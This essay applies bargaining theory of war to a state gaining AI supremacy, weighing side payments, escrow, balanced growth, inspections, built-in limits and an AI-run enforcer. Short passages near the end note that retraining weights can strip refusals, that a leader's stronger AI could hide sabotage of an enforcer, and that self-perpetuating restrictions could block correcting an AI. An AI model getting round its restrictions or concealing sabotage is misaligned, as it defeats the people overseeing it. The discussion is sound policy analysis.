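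These percentages matter only if the promise binds the leader. Otherwise the rival still compares 1 this year with at least 3 from fighting, however much richer the leader expects to become.

### What usually keeps a state to its word

Oscar Delaney of IAPS applies Fearon's theory to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* He compares the problem to a ceasefire in Ukraine. Ukraine might be willing to give up some territory to end the war, but without security guarantees it could not trust Russia not to return for more a few years later.

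Other countries trade and cooperate less with a state that breaks treaties, but Delaney thinks this is only a weak deterrent even today, and no deterrent to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. He does not think a rival would find the leader's superintelligence intolerable in itself. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone, its offer would look very attractive compared with risking nuclear war. On this view, a rival might attack even if it likes the leader's terms, because it doubts the leader will keep them.

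Delaney's conclusion depends on the advantage being decisive. If other states could still hurt the leader, the rival could put some trust in the promise.

### Bigger temptations and new governments

Patell and Guest describe two problems with the leader's promise. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the leader today may be trivial once AI has made the leader far richer and stronger. A fine equal to 10% of the leader's present output would be 0.1% of its output after a hundredfold expansion. The type shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. A new government may want to dominate the rival, or the existing one may become more aggressive as domination becomes feasible.

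A leader might try to prove its good intentions by accepting some loss. Patell and Guest model this with a leader that is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader accepts a loss of some size, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose a preventive attack would inflict a loss of 10 on each side, and exploiting the advantage is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The leader might first try to show that it is restrained by taking on a sunk cost, an immediate loss that it bears whatever it does later, such as scrapping a fleet of expensive bombers. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the attack and also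 gain the chance to exploit its advantage. The rival learns nothing from the sunk cost, because an aggressive leader would accept any loss that a restrained one would.

Sunk costs are better at making threats credible than promises of restraint. A government that mobilises its army at great expense shows that it cares about the dispute, since one that did not care would be less willing to pay. But a government that plans to break a promise of restraint is the one that most wants its rival to trust it, so it would also be willing to pay. A large cash gift therefore compensates the rival but is not evidence of good intentions. Spreading the cost over later years makes no difference if the leader has to pay whether or not it keeps the promise.

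A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise is more useful, because even an aggressive leader will keep its word if the penalty is larger than 50. Both kinds of leader will accept such a penalty, so the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it can rely on the promise from either kind.

Patell and Guest find one exception, where the penalty would also expose an aggressive leader. Such a leader might fear that the rival would eventually catch up if it didn't use its advantage. Suppose it expected to lose 15 that way. With a penalty above 60, it would lose more than 10 whether it kept the promise or broke it, so it would rather face a preventive attack now than make the promise. Its refusal would reveal that it was aggressive. A government that could otherwise gain supremacy peacefully seems unlikely to think this way, and even if it did, sunk costs would not expose it.

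Patell and Guest doubt that damage to the leader's reputation would be a large enough penalty to make it keep its promise. Voters may not punish their government for cheating an adversary, especially if they benefit, and a leader with AI supremacy may no longer need other governments' trust. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the risk to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible, but this is more encouraging for states that expect to keep needing each other. The leader would probably still have some reason to protect its reputation, since a government might prefer admiration to ruling over a resentful world, but the rival would be taking a great risk if it relied on that preference.

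The type shift problem can defeat a deal even when the rival fully trusts the present leader. Suppose the rival would lose 50 if it were dominated and 10 if it launched a preventive attack, and no available penalty would stop an aggressive government from dominating it. The rival will then hold back only if it thinks the chance of such a government being in power when the advantage arrives is at most 20%. If each election had a 5% chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance that at least one of the next five would do so is about 23%. Countries without competitive elections also change leaders, and foreigners may find those changes harder to predict.

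Past conduct gives a rival only limited evidence about whether the promise would be kept, because no official has ever had the kind of power that AI supremacy would bring.

### Peace by small steps

In the models reviewed in *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), two states that know each other's strength but cannot make binding promises still avoid war if there is no limit on what one can pay the other immediately. In the worked case, the leader could pay the rival 3 this year and nothing afterwards. The rival would do as well as it would by fighting, and the leader would keep 7 instead of the 5 it expects from conflict.

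The leader in the worked case has only 1 to give this year. Baliga and Sjöström show that war can break out when a state can pay only from its current output, even if the two sides know everything about each other. In their example, a country must seize its neighbour's productive assets now or never, perhaps because its strength is declining. The neighbour wants to borrow money to buy peace, but bankers refuse to lend because nobody can force a sovereign state to repay.

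An AI leader might have better credit. Its own citizens could lend it money in the hope of sharing the gains from AI, and they might trust its courts more than foreigners would. It could also hand over existing assets such as gold or computing equipment. The equipment might make the rival more dangerous, but Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Beviá and Corchón showing that a transfer can also discourage the recipient from attacking, because it has more to lose and less to take from its opponent.

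If power shifts slowly, peace can last even when the leader can offer only this year's benefits. For example, if the rival's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year instead of collapsing all at once, the leader can give the rival just enough each year to make waiting as good as fighting.

| Year | Rival's chance of winning | Value of fighting | Payment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
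| 1 | 40% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 35% | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 30% | 2 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the first year, for instance, the rival gets 0.75 and keeps the option of fighting next year, which is worth 2.25 today (0.9 × 2.5). Together these equal the 3 it could expect from fighting now. The leader has to pay each year because the rival could still attack the year after. By the time the payments stop, the rival has received the equivalent of 3 today.

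The limit on how fast power can shift is tight. If the rival's chance fell from 40% to below about 32% in the first year, the leader would need more than that year's benefits to compensate the rival. A rival that bargained well after the shift could tolerate a faster fall, but not a fall to 5%.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which the concession itself makes the other side stronger. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon found that a state need not refuse the first concession, even though more demands will follow, as long as each small concession causes only a small change in power. The stronger side then asks for a little at a time, and never for so much that the other would rather fight.

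In Baliga and Sjöström's version, two countries divide a fixed resource such as land, and one of them makes all the demands. In the simplest case, a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resource. If the leader starts with 60%, and the cost of conflict and the discount factor are the same as in the worked case, it takes one more percentage point each year. After 30 years the rival has 10% left, which is not worth fighting for, and the leader takes the rest in one step. The rival loses everything without a war, through what Baliga and Sjöström call "salami tactics".

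The process can also stop partway if the leader's chance of winning does not keep up with its share of the resource. With the same figures, a division can last indefinitely if the leader holds 70% of the resource but would have only a 60% chance of winning. A rival with secure nuclear weapons might be in that position, since losing ground in AI would not remove its ability to retaliate.

A sudden AI lead would break Fearon's condition. If one more advance in automated research gave the leader the means to disarm the rival, accepting that advance would be like giving up a mountain pass that protects the whole country, and the rival would have no later chance to resist. In Fearon's model, patient states may fight over any such jump, however small. Powell considers this result fragile because it assumes that war causes a fixed loss, which hardly matters to states that look far ahead. If war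 instead destroys a fifth of all future benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a fight, and in the worked case it is 35.

Whether AI would cause a jump of that size is uncertain. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the rival's ability to do harm may never fall close to zero, and the leader will have reason to keep paying.

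Even a gradual shift might not look gradual to the rival. The peaceful outcomes that Baliga and Sjöström describe require each side to know how strong the other is. AI companies and governments keep some of their progress secret, so the rival might see nothing for a year and then discover the leader is far ahead. It might also attack because it wrongly believed the leader had pulled far ahead. A leader that wanted to proceed in small steps would therefore have to let the rival see them.

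### If paying becomes cheap

A leader made immensely rich by AI might keep paying because it would hardly notice the expense. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in future benefits cut the share of those benefits that the rival needed from 22% to 2.2%. The leader's citizens might also think it petty to break a treaty over so little.

Great wealth can also make a deal possible despite some distrust. If the rival thinks there is some chance each year that the leader will permanently stop paying, it will want a larger share to make up for the risk. The next table again assumes that conflict would prevent the growth.

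| Chance each year that payments end for good | Share needed without growth | Share needed with tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 96% | 9.6% |
| 50% | No share is enough | 24% |

With tenfold growth, even a rival that sees only a 50% chance each year that the leader will pay could accept a promise of 24%. This is the best argument for expecting a deal to work without a strong guarantee. It holds only if the rival believes the leader will probably pay for at least a year or two, and if the leader has some reason to pay.

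A government that can afford a payment may still not make it, as the record of foreign aid shows. A leader that saves only 2.2% by defaulting gains little, but it also loses nothing if the rival can no longer punish it. A quarrel over human rights or a change of president might then be enough to end the payments. Promising a larger share to reassure a nervous rival also makes default more tempting, so the chance of default in the table may rise with the share.

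Money is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. The rival wants to remain independent, and the leader may have to give up much more to respect that independence. A government that would gladly pay the rival every year might still refuse to let it rebuild its army or develop AI in secret.

### Doubt about the shift

The worked case assumes the rival is certain it will lose its power. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes much easier if the rival is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

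Suppose the rival puts the chance of the first at 50%, the chance of the second at 50% if the first is true, and the chance of the third at 60% if both are true. Its estimated chance of being dominated is then 15%. In the earlier example, where the rival would lose 50 if dominated and 10 if it launched a preventive attack, it would attack only if that chance were above 20%, so the leader would not need to reassure it. If the rival became convinced that the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage, its estimate would rise to 60%. To prevent an attack, the leader would then have to persuade it that the chance was at most 20%, a third of what it believed.

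The same kind of doubt makes a cash payment more effective. In the worked case, if the rival's strength has only a 10% chance of collapsing next year, the rival will probably still be able to fight if it waits, so the leader can satisfy it with a payment of 0.57 this year. A payment can keep the peace without any binding promise as long as the chance of a collapse is no higher than about 26%.

The rival might also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up or has other strengths to develop. A promise then has to last only until the balance is restored. In the election example, the risk of an aggressive government would be about 19% after four elections, just low enough for the rival to hold back.

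This kind of reassurance may weaken over time. As AI improves, a rival that was counting on failure or delay will have less reason to do so. A single breakthrough could raise its estimate of the chance of a collapse from 10% to 50%. The payment needed would then rise from 0.57 to 1.65, more than the leader has to give that year.

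## Ways to make the promise hold

If the rival expects a sudden loss of power, yearly payments may not keep the peace, and the leader needs another way to guarantee the deal. The options range from paying everything at the start, which requires almost no trust from the rival, to putting the strongest weapons under an AI system that both states would have to trust. The table lists them roughly from least to most trust required.

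| Device | What the leader gives up | What the rival has to check | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Money or goods, before power shifts | That they have arrived and are genuine | Yes |
| Escrow | Assets that a third party holds | That the third party can and will withhold them | Yes for money, untried for AI chips |
| Balanced growth | The chance to pull far ahead | The size and strength of the leader's AI programme | For missiles, not yet for AI |
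| Legal limits | Some freedom to use force | That secret programmes obey the law | Yes, but weak |
| Limits built into AI or weapons | Some capabilities or uses | That no unrestricted version exists | Mostly speculative |
| AI-run enforcer | Control of the strongest weapons | That nobody has sabotaged the AI | Speculative |

### Paying before power shifts

Once the rival has gold in its own vaults, it no longer needs the leader to keep a promise to pay. But the leader can hand over only what it has, which in the previous section's worked example was a third of what the rival wanted. The US government, for example, owns about 261 million ounces of gold. At $4,000 an ounce, that would be worth roughly $1 trillion, or about 3% of annual US GDP.

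A rival could also attack after being paid in full. The two sides can reduce this danger by trading small payments for small acts of disarmament. In the worked case, every five percentage points of the rival's chance of winning are worth 0.5 to it. The leader could pay slightly more than 0.5 each time the rival cut its chance by five points, for example by dismantling a group of missiles. After six quick rounds, the rival's chance would have fallen from 40% to 10%, and it would gain nothing by fighting. The leader would have paid just over 3 in total. If either side stopped partway, the other would have lost only about 0.5.

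The leader would still need to come up with the full 3 before its AI progress outpaced the schedule of instalments. If that progress cut the rival's chance of winning faster than the rival was selling it, the rival would lose some of that chance without being paid for it. If the leader paid in AI chips, each instalment would restore some of the strength the rival had just given up, so the rival would have to disarm further at each step.

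### Putting assets in someone else's hands

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets for parties that don't trust each other. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could deposit something valuable, which it would get back only if it left the rival alone. Unlike a gift to the rival, the deposit would give the leader something to lose by attacking later.

Hostile states have used escrow before. In January 1981, as part of the deal to free 52 American hostages in Iran, the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria authorised the release of the money once the hostages had left Iran. A prisoner exchange in September 2023 was less encouraging. As part of that deal, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved to Qatar, where Iran was supposed to be able to spend it on humanitarian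 goods. Weeks later, when the American prisoners were already home and Hamas had attacked Israel, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar not to let Iran use the money for the time being.

If the leader deposits assets with a third party to guarantee its restraint and gets them back on a fixed date, it can behave well until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader instead deposit something it can use without ever getting it back. It could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and train and run its systems on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit a set number of years after the leader's AI reached some threshold, which would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate a new arrangement.

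The rival would have to check that the chips were there, that the host could cut them off, and that the leader couldn't manage without them. Suppose 40% of the leader's computing power is abroad. If the leader doubles its capacity at home and adds nothing abroad, the share falls to 25%, so the deal would have to fix the share abroad rather than the number of chips. Even then, the leader could keep copies of its trained systems and any weapons they had already helped design.

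The size of the deposit is another difficulty. To deter the aggressive leader in the previous section, which stood to gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, the deposit would have to be worth more than 50. A deposit that large may be politically impossible today, and the power shift problem could make a smaller one trivial to the leader. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow with the economy, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government would probably sacrifice even its founding documents to dominate the world. Forethought, discussing deals between private parties, adds that escrow can't hold wealth nobody owns yet. The leader could therefore use a deposit to back a promise of future AI wealth, but couldn't deposit the wealth itself.

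Finally, the leader might take the deposit back by force. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100 to outweigh a gain of 50 from breaking the promise. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw the leader attack the rival, so the leader would have to strike both at once. But the holder would have to notice the attack, which could be covert, and dare to punish a state with AI supremacy.

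Patell and Guest also consider making the punishment automatic. For example, a switch could cut the power to the leader's main military data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike (an attack designed to prevent serious retaliation). They compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious breach and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in August 2025, and the sanctions came back into force the next month, though Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them. A physical switch would not depend on states' cooperation in this way. But a false alarm could cripple the leader's defences, and the rival would have a reason to cause one.

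### Growing in step

Two states could also agree to keep growing in proportion, so that neither becomes strong enough to ignore the other. If one grows too fast, the other retaliates on a similar scale. According to Forethought, this can work only if each state can see the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

Suppose the leader would gain 0.5 immediately by growing faster than the deal allows, but would lose 0.2 every year, starting next year, because the rival would retaliate. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the worked case, those losses have a present value of 1.8, so the leader has no reason to cheat. Now suppose cheating also has a 10% chance of giving the leader supremacy worth 20, after which the rival couldn't punish it. The expected gain rises to 2.5 and the expected loss from punishment falls to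 about 1.6, so the leader cheats.

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia came closer to meeting the conditions. The New START treaty, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Hiding 50 extra warheads would not have let either side disarm the other. Forethought worries that AI may be different, because a state might secretly assemble the technology it needs to break away. As a remedy, each state could leave the other a way to disable its AI, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers open to retaliation. A state would then need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the deal.

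Under such an agreement, the leader may stay ahead but gives up the chance of AI supremacy. The rival should therefore ask for less compensation than it would for accepting supremacy, but the leader also gains less.

A recent proposal shows how hard it may be for the two sides to agree on the balance. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan asks both countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked what it was doing.

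Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this leaves the main dispute unsettled. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States instead kept a decisive lead, China would see the agreement as containment. Friedman's objection also supports side payments. If the United States won't give up its lead, it could offer China something other than algorithms, though China would then have to trust a stronger partner.

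States could limit the risks by agreeing on less. Forethought suggests a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again before it ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. When the 30 years ended in 1991, no member asked for a review, and the members signed a ban on mining instead. But Antarctica had not made any of them much stronger in the meantime. If AI had greatly strengthened one side, that side would demand better terms in the next negotiation.

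An end date also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the example above, with only three years of the deal left, the leader would lose 0.49 if punished, which is less than the 0.5 it would gain by cheating. The rival can foresee this and may start racing earlier to strengthen its position for the next negotiation, so the deal could collapse well before it expires.

### What inspectors could check

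Counting computers may be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts a covert programme's chance of winning below 10%, and concludes that secretly continuing to race would not be worth it. A reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the covert programme never won. That worry is reasonable if China would lose little by getting caught. Regular side payments would give China more to lose, because they would stop if inspectors found the programme.

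Inspections of this kind do more to reassure the leader than the rival. If the rival has promised to stop training advanced systems, the leader mainly needs to look for chips and data centres. But the leader is allowed to have powerful AI, so the rival needs to know what that AI can do and how the leader will use it. Patell and Guest argue that the rival would have to believe both that the systems it knows about can't or won't help to dominate it and that no other highly capable systems exist. To check the second claim, inspectors might have to track much of the computing power in the United States.

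Checking the systems themselves would be harder, partly because the leader would want to hide how it built them. An inspector might find that a system refuses to plan an attack, but anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to comply. The rival would therefore need continuing evidence that nobody had altered the system. It would also have to worry that an AI that refused to design weapons might still help with ordinary scientific research, and that the leader could then turn the results into weapons without the AI's help.

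The United States and China are a long way from such inspections. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said in September the new dialogue would meet by November. Bessent's outline of its agenda, as reported by The Straits Times, did not mention inspections. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

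### Limits on the leader

The leader's legislature could make it harder to use AI against the rival. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order smaller attacks without its approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report such an attack within 48 hours and generally to end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves it. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes on Libya didn't count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit didn't apply. The Trump administration said it needed no approval from Congress to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

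Patell and Guest propose requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. This would give opponents of an attack a chance to object, and ignoring them would hurt a president politically. Congress hasn't passed any of the recent war powers reform bills that Patell and Guest discuss, and AI could make such laws easy to avoid. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an automated first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

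Secret operations are a bigger gap. The president must normally tell Congress's intelligence committees about covert action, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members and keep the rest uninformed indefinitely. The Defense Department can also restrict what Congress learns about its most secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest suggest ending these exceptions for weapons developed with AI. They acknowledge that new rules could backfire by making the rival think such weapons were about to appear. Even if the rules worked, the rival would depend on American politicians to object to an attack that might benefit their own country.

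The leader could also build restraint into its AI. Developers write model specifications, documents that describe how they want a system to behave, and then train the system to follow them. A specification could include a rule that the AI must respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. Developers can do this now, but training doesn't always work, and a government could remove the rule or use another system. Patell and Guest therefore see a sovereignty rule mainly as a signal, which the leader could strengthen by making changes public and limiting access to versions without the rule. Special hardware might also prevent AI systems from gaining certain dangerous capabilities, but its developers think it could take several years to develop.

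Another proposal is to build weapons that work only in defence, which the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields in 1987. Such a weapon would have to recognise an attack before it could fire. The leader might fake an attack to unlock it, or the rival might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would also push for rules that it privately knew how to cheat. A simpler lock could disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace, since the missile would only have to track its own location. Nuclear weapons already have locks, but these prevent unauthorised use, not use by the government that owns the weapons.

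Active shields would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and the rival would have to know that the leader wasn't secretly building ordinary weapons to replace them. Missile defences would also remain a danger, because they fully meet the definition of an active shield.

AI systems already help to develop the systems that replace them, so any limit built into AI must also carry over to its successors. Patell and Guest consider an AI that refuses to help build any successor without the same restriction. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing the restriction on intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60%. Designers would also have to make the restriction hard to change, which could prevent them from correcting an AI that had learned the wrong goals. Reassuring a rival that the leader won't conquer it might therefore require increasing the risk that both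 lose control of AI.

### An enforcer run by AI

Within a country, people can rely on contracts because courts and police enforce them. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that the American states created an enforcer over themselves when they gave a federal government control of military force. Rival great powers have never trusted any institution enough to do the same. The essay argues that they might trust AI, because people could design it to follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

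In the least demanding version, each state would put its own AI in charge of retaliation. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. AI could respond to small breaches with small punishments, and it would retaliate even if its government no longer saw any point. Each state could also install an AI that would damage its own country if its government broke the deal, but the other state would have to check that the AI would carry out this threat.

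More ambitiously, the United States and China could build an impartial, AI-controlled military strong enough to punish either of them. If people ran it, both governments would have a strong incentive to seize it. Forethought thinks this is less of a problem if the two sides design the AI together, because its motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, but Patell and Guest describe making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem.

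*Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic because a deal only needs to be better than the alternative. In the worked case, an enforcer that guaranteed the leader 60% of the benefits and the rival 40% would give them 6 and 4, compared with 5 and 3 from conflict. The leader could then accept up to about a 17% chance that the enforcer would fail and leave it with nothing, and the rival up to 25%. The two states' AI systems could inspect each other or jointly train the enforcer, and the states could keep its weights in joint custody. The essay also expects governments to have automated much of their militaries by then, so they would already be relying on AI.

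One state might still sabotage the enforcer. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights doesn't by itself show how it will behave, and that every method of verification needs verifying too. This is especially worrying for the rival, because the leader's better AI could probably hide sabotage from the rival's. The rival might do better to insist on a design simple enough for it to understand, even if that design enforced the deal less precisely.

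The enforcer could also work as intended and still produce a terrible settlement. The AI systems negotiating the deal might be loyal to each country's political leaders instead of the country itself, and *Freeing Thucydides* warns that those leaders could divide the world's wealth among themselves and make the arrangement permanent. An AI enforcer would not grow old, and no outside power could overthrow it. Deals that expire, as Forethought suggests, would reduce this danger but bring back the problem of what happens after they end.

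Timing may be the hardest problem. The leader has the most reason to accept an enforcer while it is still unsure of winning, but the technology may not be ready by then. One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* asked whether AI would improve cooperation faster than it increased the risk of one state taking everything. The essay suggests that states could begin with small agreements and expand them as trust grew. Forethought is unsure whether a deal to share resources on this scale is possible, but is more hopeful than not. It thinks officials may find the most promising mechanisms too strange to use.

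An effective enforcer, like balanced growth, would require the leader to give up supremacy before gaining it, in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits.

### When peace costs more than war

Even if these devices work, they have to be worth the expense. The models so far assume that peace is free, but states may have to pay for inspections and keep large armed forces in case the deal fails. Powell recognised this expense as a separate cause of war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring a threat with the cost of trying to eliminate it. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, developed this idea, showing that if peace costs the two sides more than war, no division of the benefits can satisfy both.

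In the worked case, the benefits are worth 10 in total and the two states together expect 8 from conflict. Suppose policing the deal costs them a combined 0.25 a year, a quarter of each year's benefits. The present value of that cost is 2.5, so peace leaves them only 7.5 to share, too little to give each state as much as it expects from fighting. To give each that much, they could spend at most 0.2 a year on policing.

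Monitoring hardware for data centres should cost far less than that, but armed forces might not. *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) compares military budgets with estimates of wartime losses and concludes that arming has cost more. Syropoulos (2025) models two countries that can either fight once and save on arms afterwards, or stay at peace and keep renegotiating under the threat of war. In the model, war destroys property and stops trade between them, so larger gains from trade can make peace more attractive, though in some cases only if one country starts with much more than the other.

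Coe argues, for example, that the cost of continuing to contain Iraq explains the American invasion of 2003. The United States had been containing Iraq with troops, air patrols and sanctions since the Gulf War of 1991. But governments can badly underestimate the cost of war. American officials had suggested that the invasion might cost $50 billion to $60 billion, and the direct cost to the United States eventually exceeded $800 billion. An AI leader or its rival could also underestimate the cost of war if it grew tired of policing a deal.

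Slowing AI down could reduce the value of peace far more than inspections would. In the earlier example where AI makes every later year's benefits ten times larger, peace is worth 91 today. If the two states delayed that growth by ten years, peace would be worth only about 38. A war that destroyed the AI would be much worse, leaving them with 8. But if the winner could capture the AI intact and enjoy the growth immediately, the two states together would expect 89 from fighting. A side payment couldn't make up the difference, because it would only move value from one state to the other.

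The states might still prefer the delay if they feared losing control of AI. If the delay removed that danger, and losing control would leave everyone with nothing, they would choose the delay once they put the chance of losing control without it above about 56%. For more patient states, with a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.9, a chance of about 23% would be enough.
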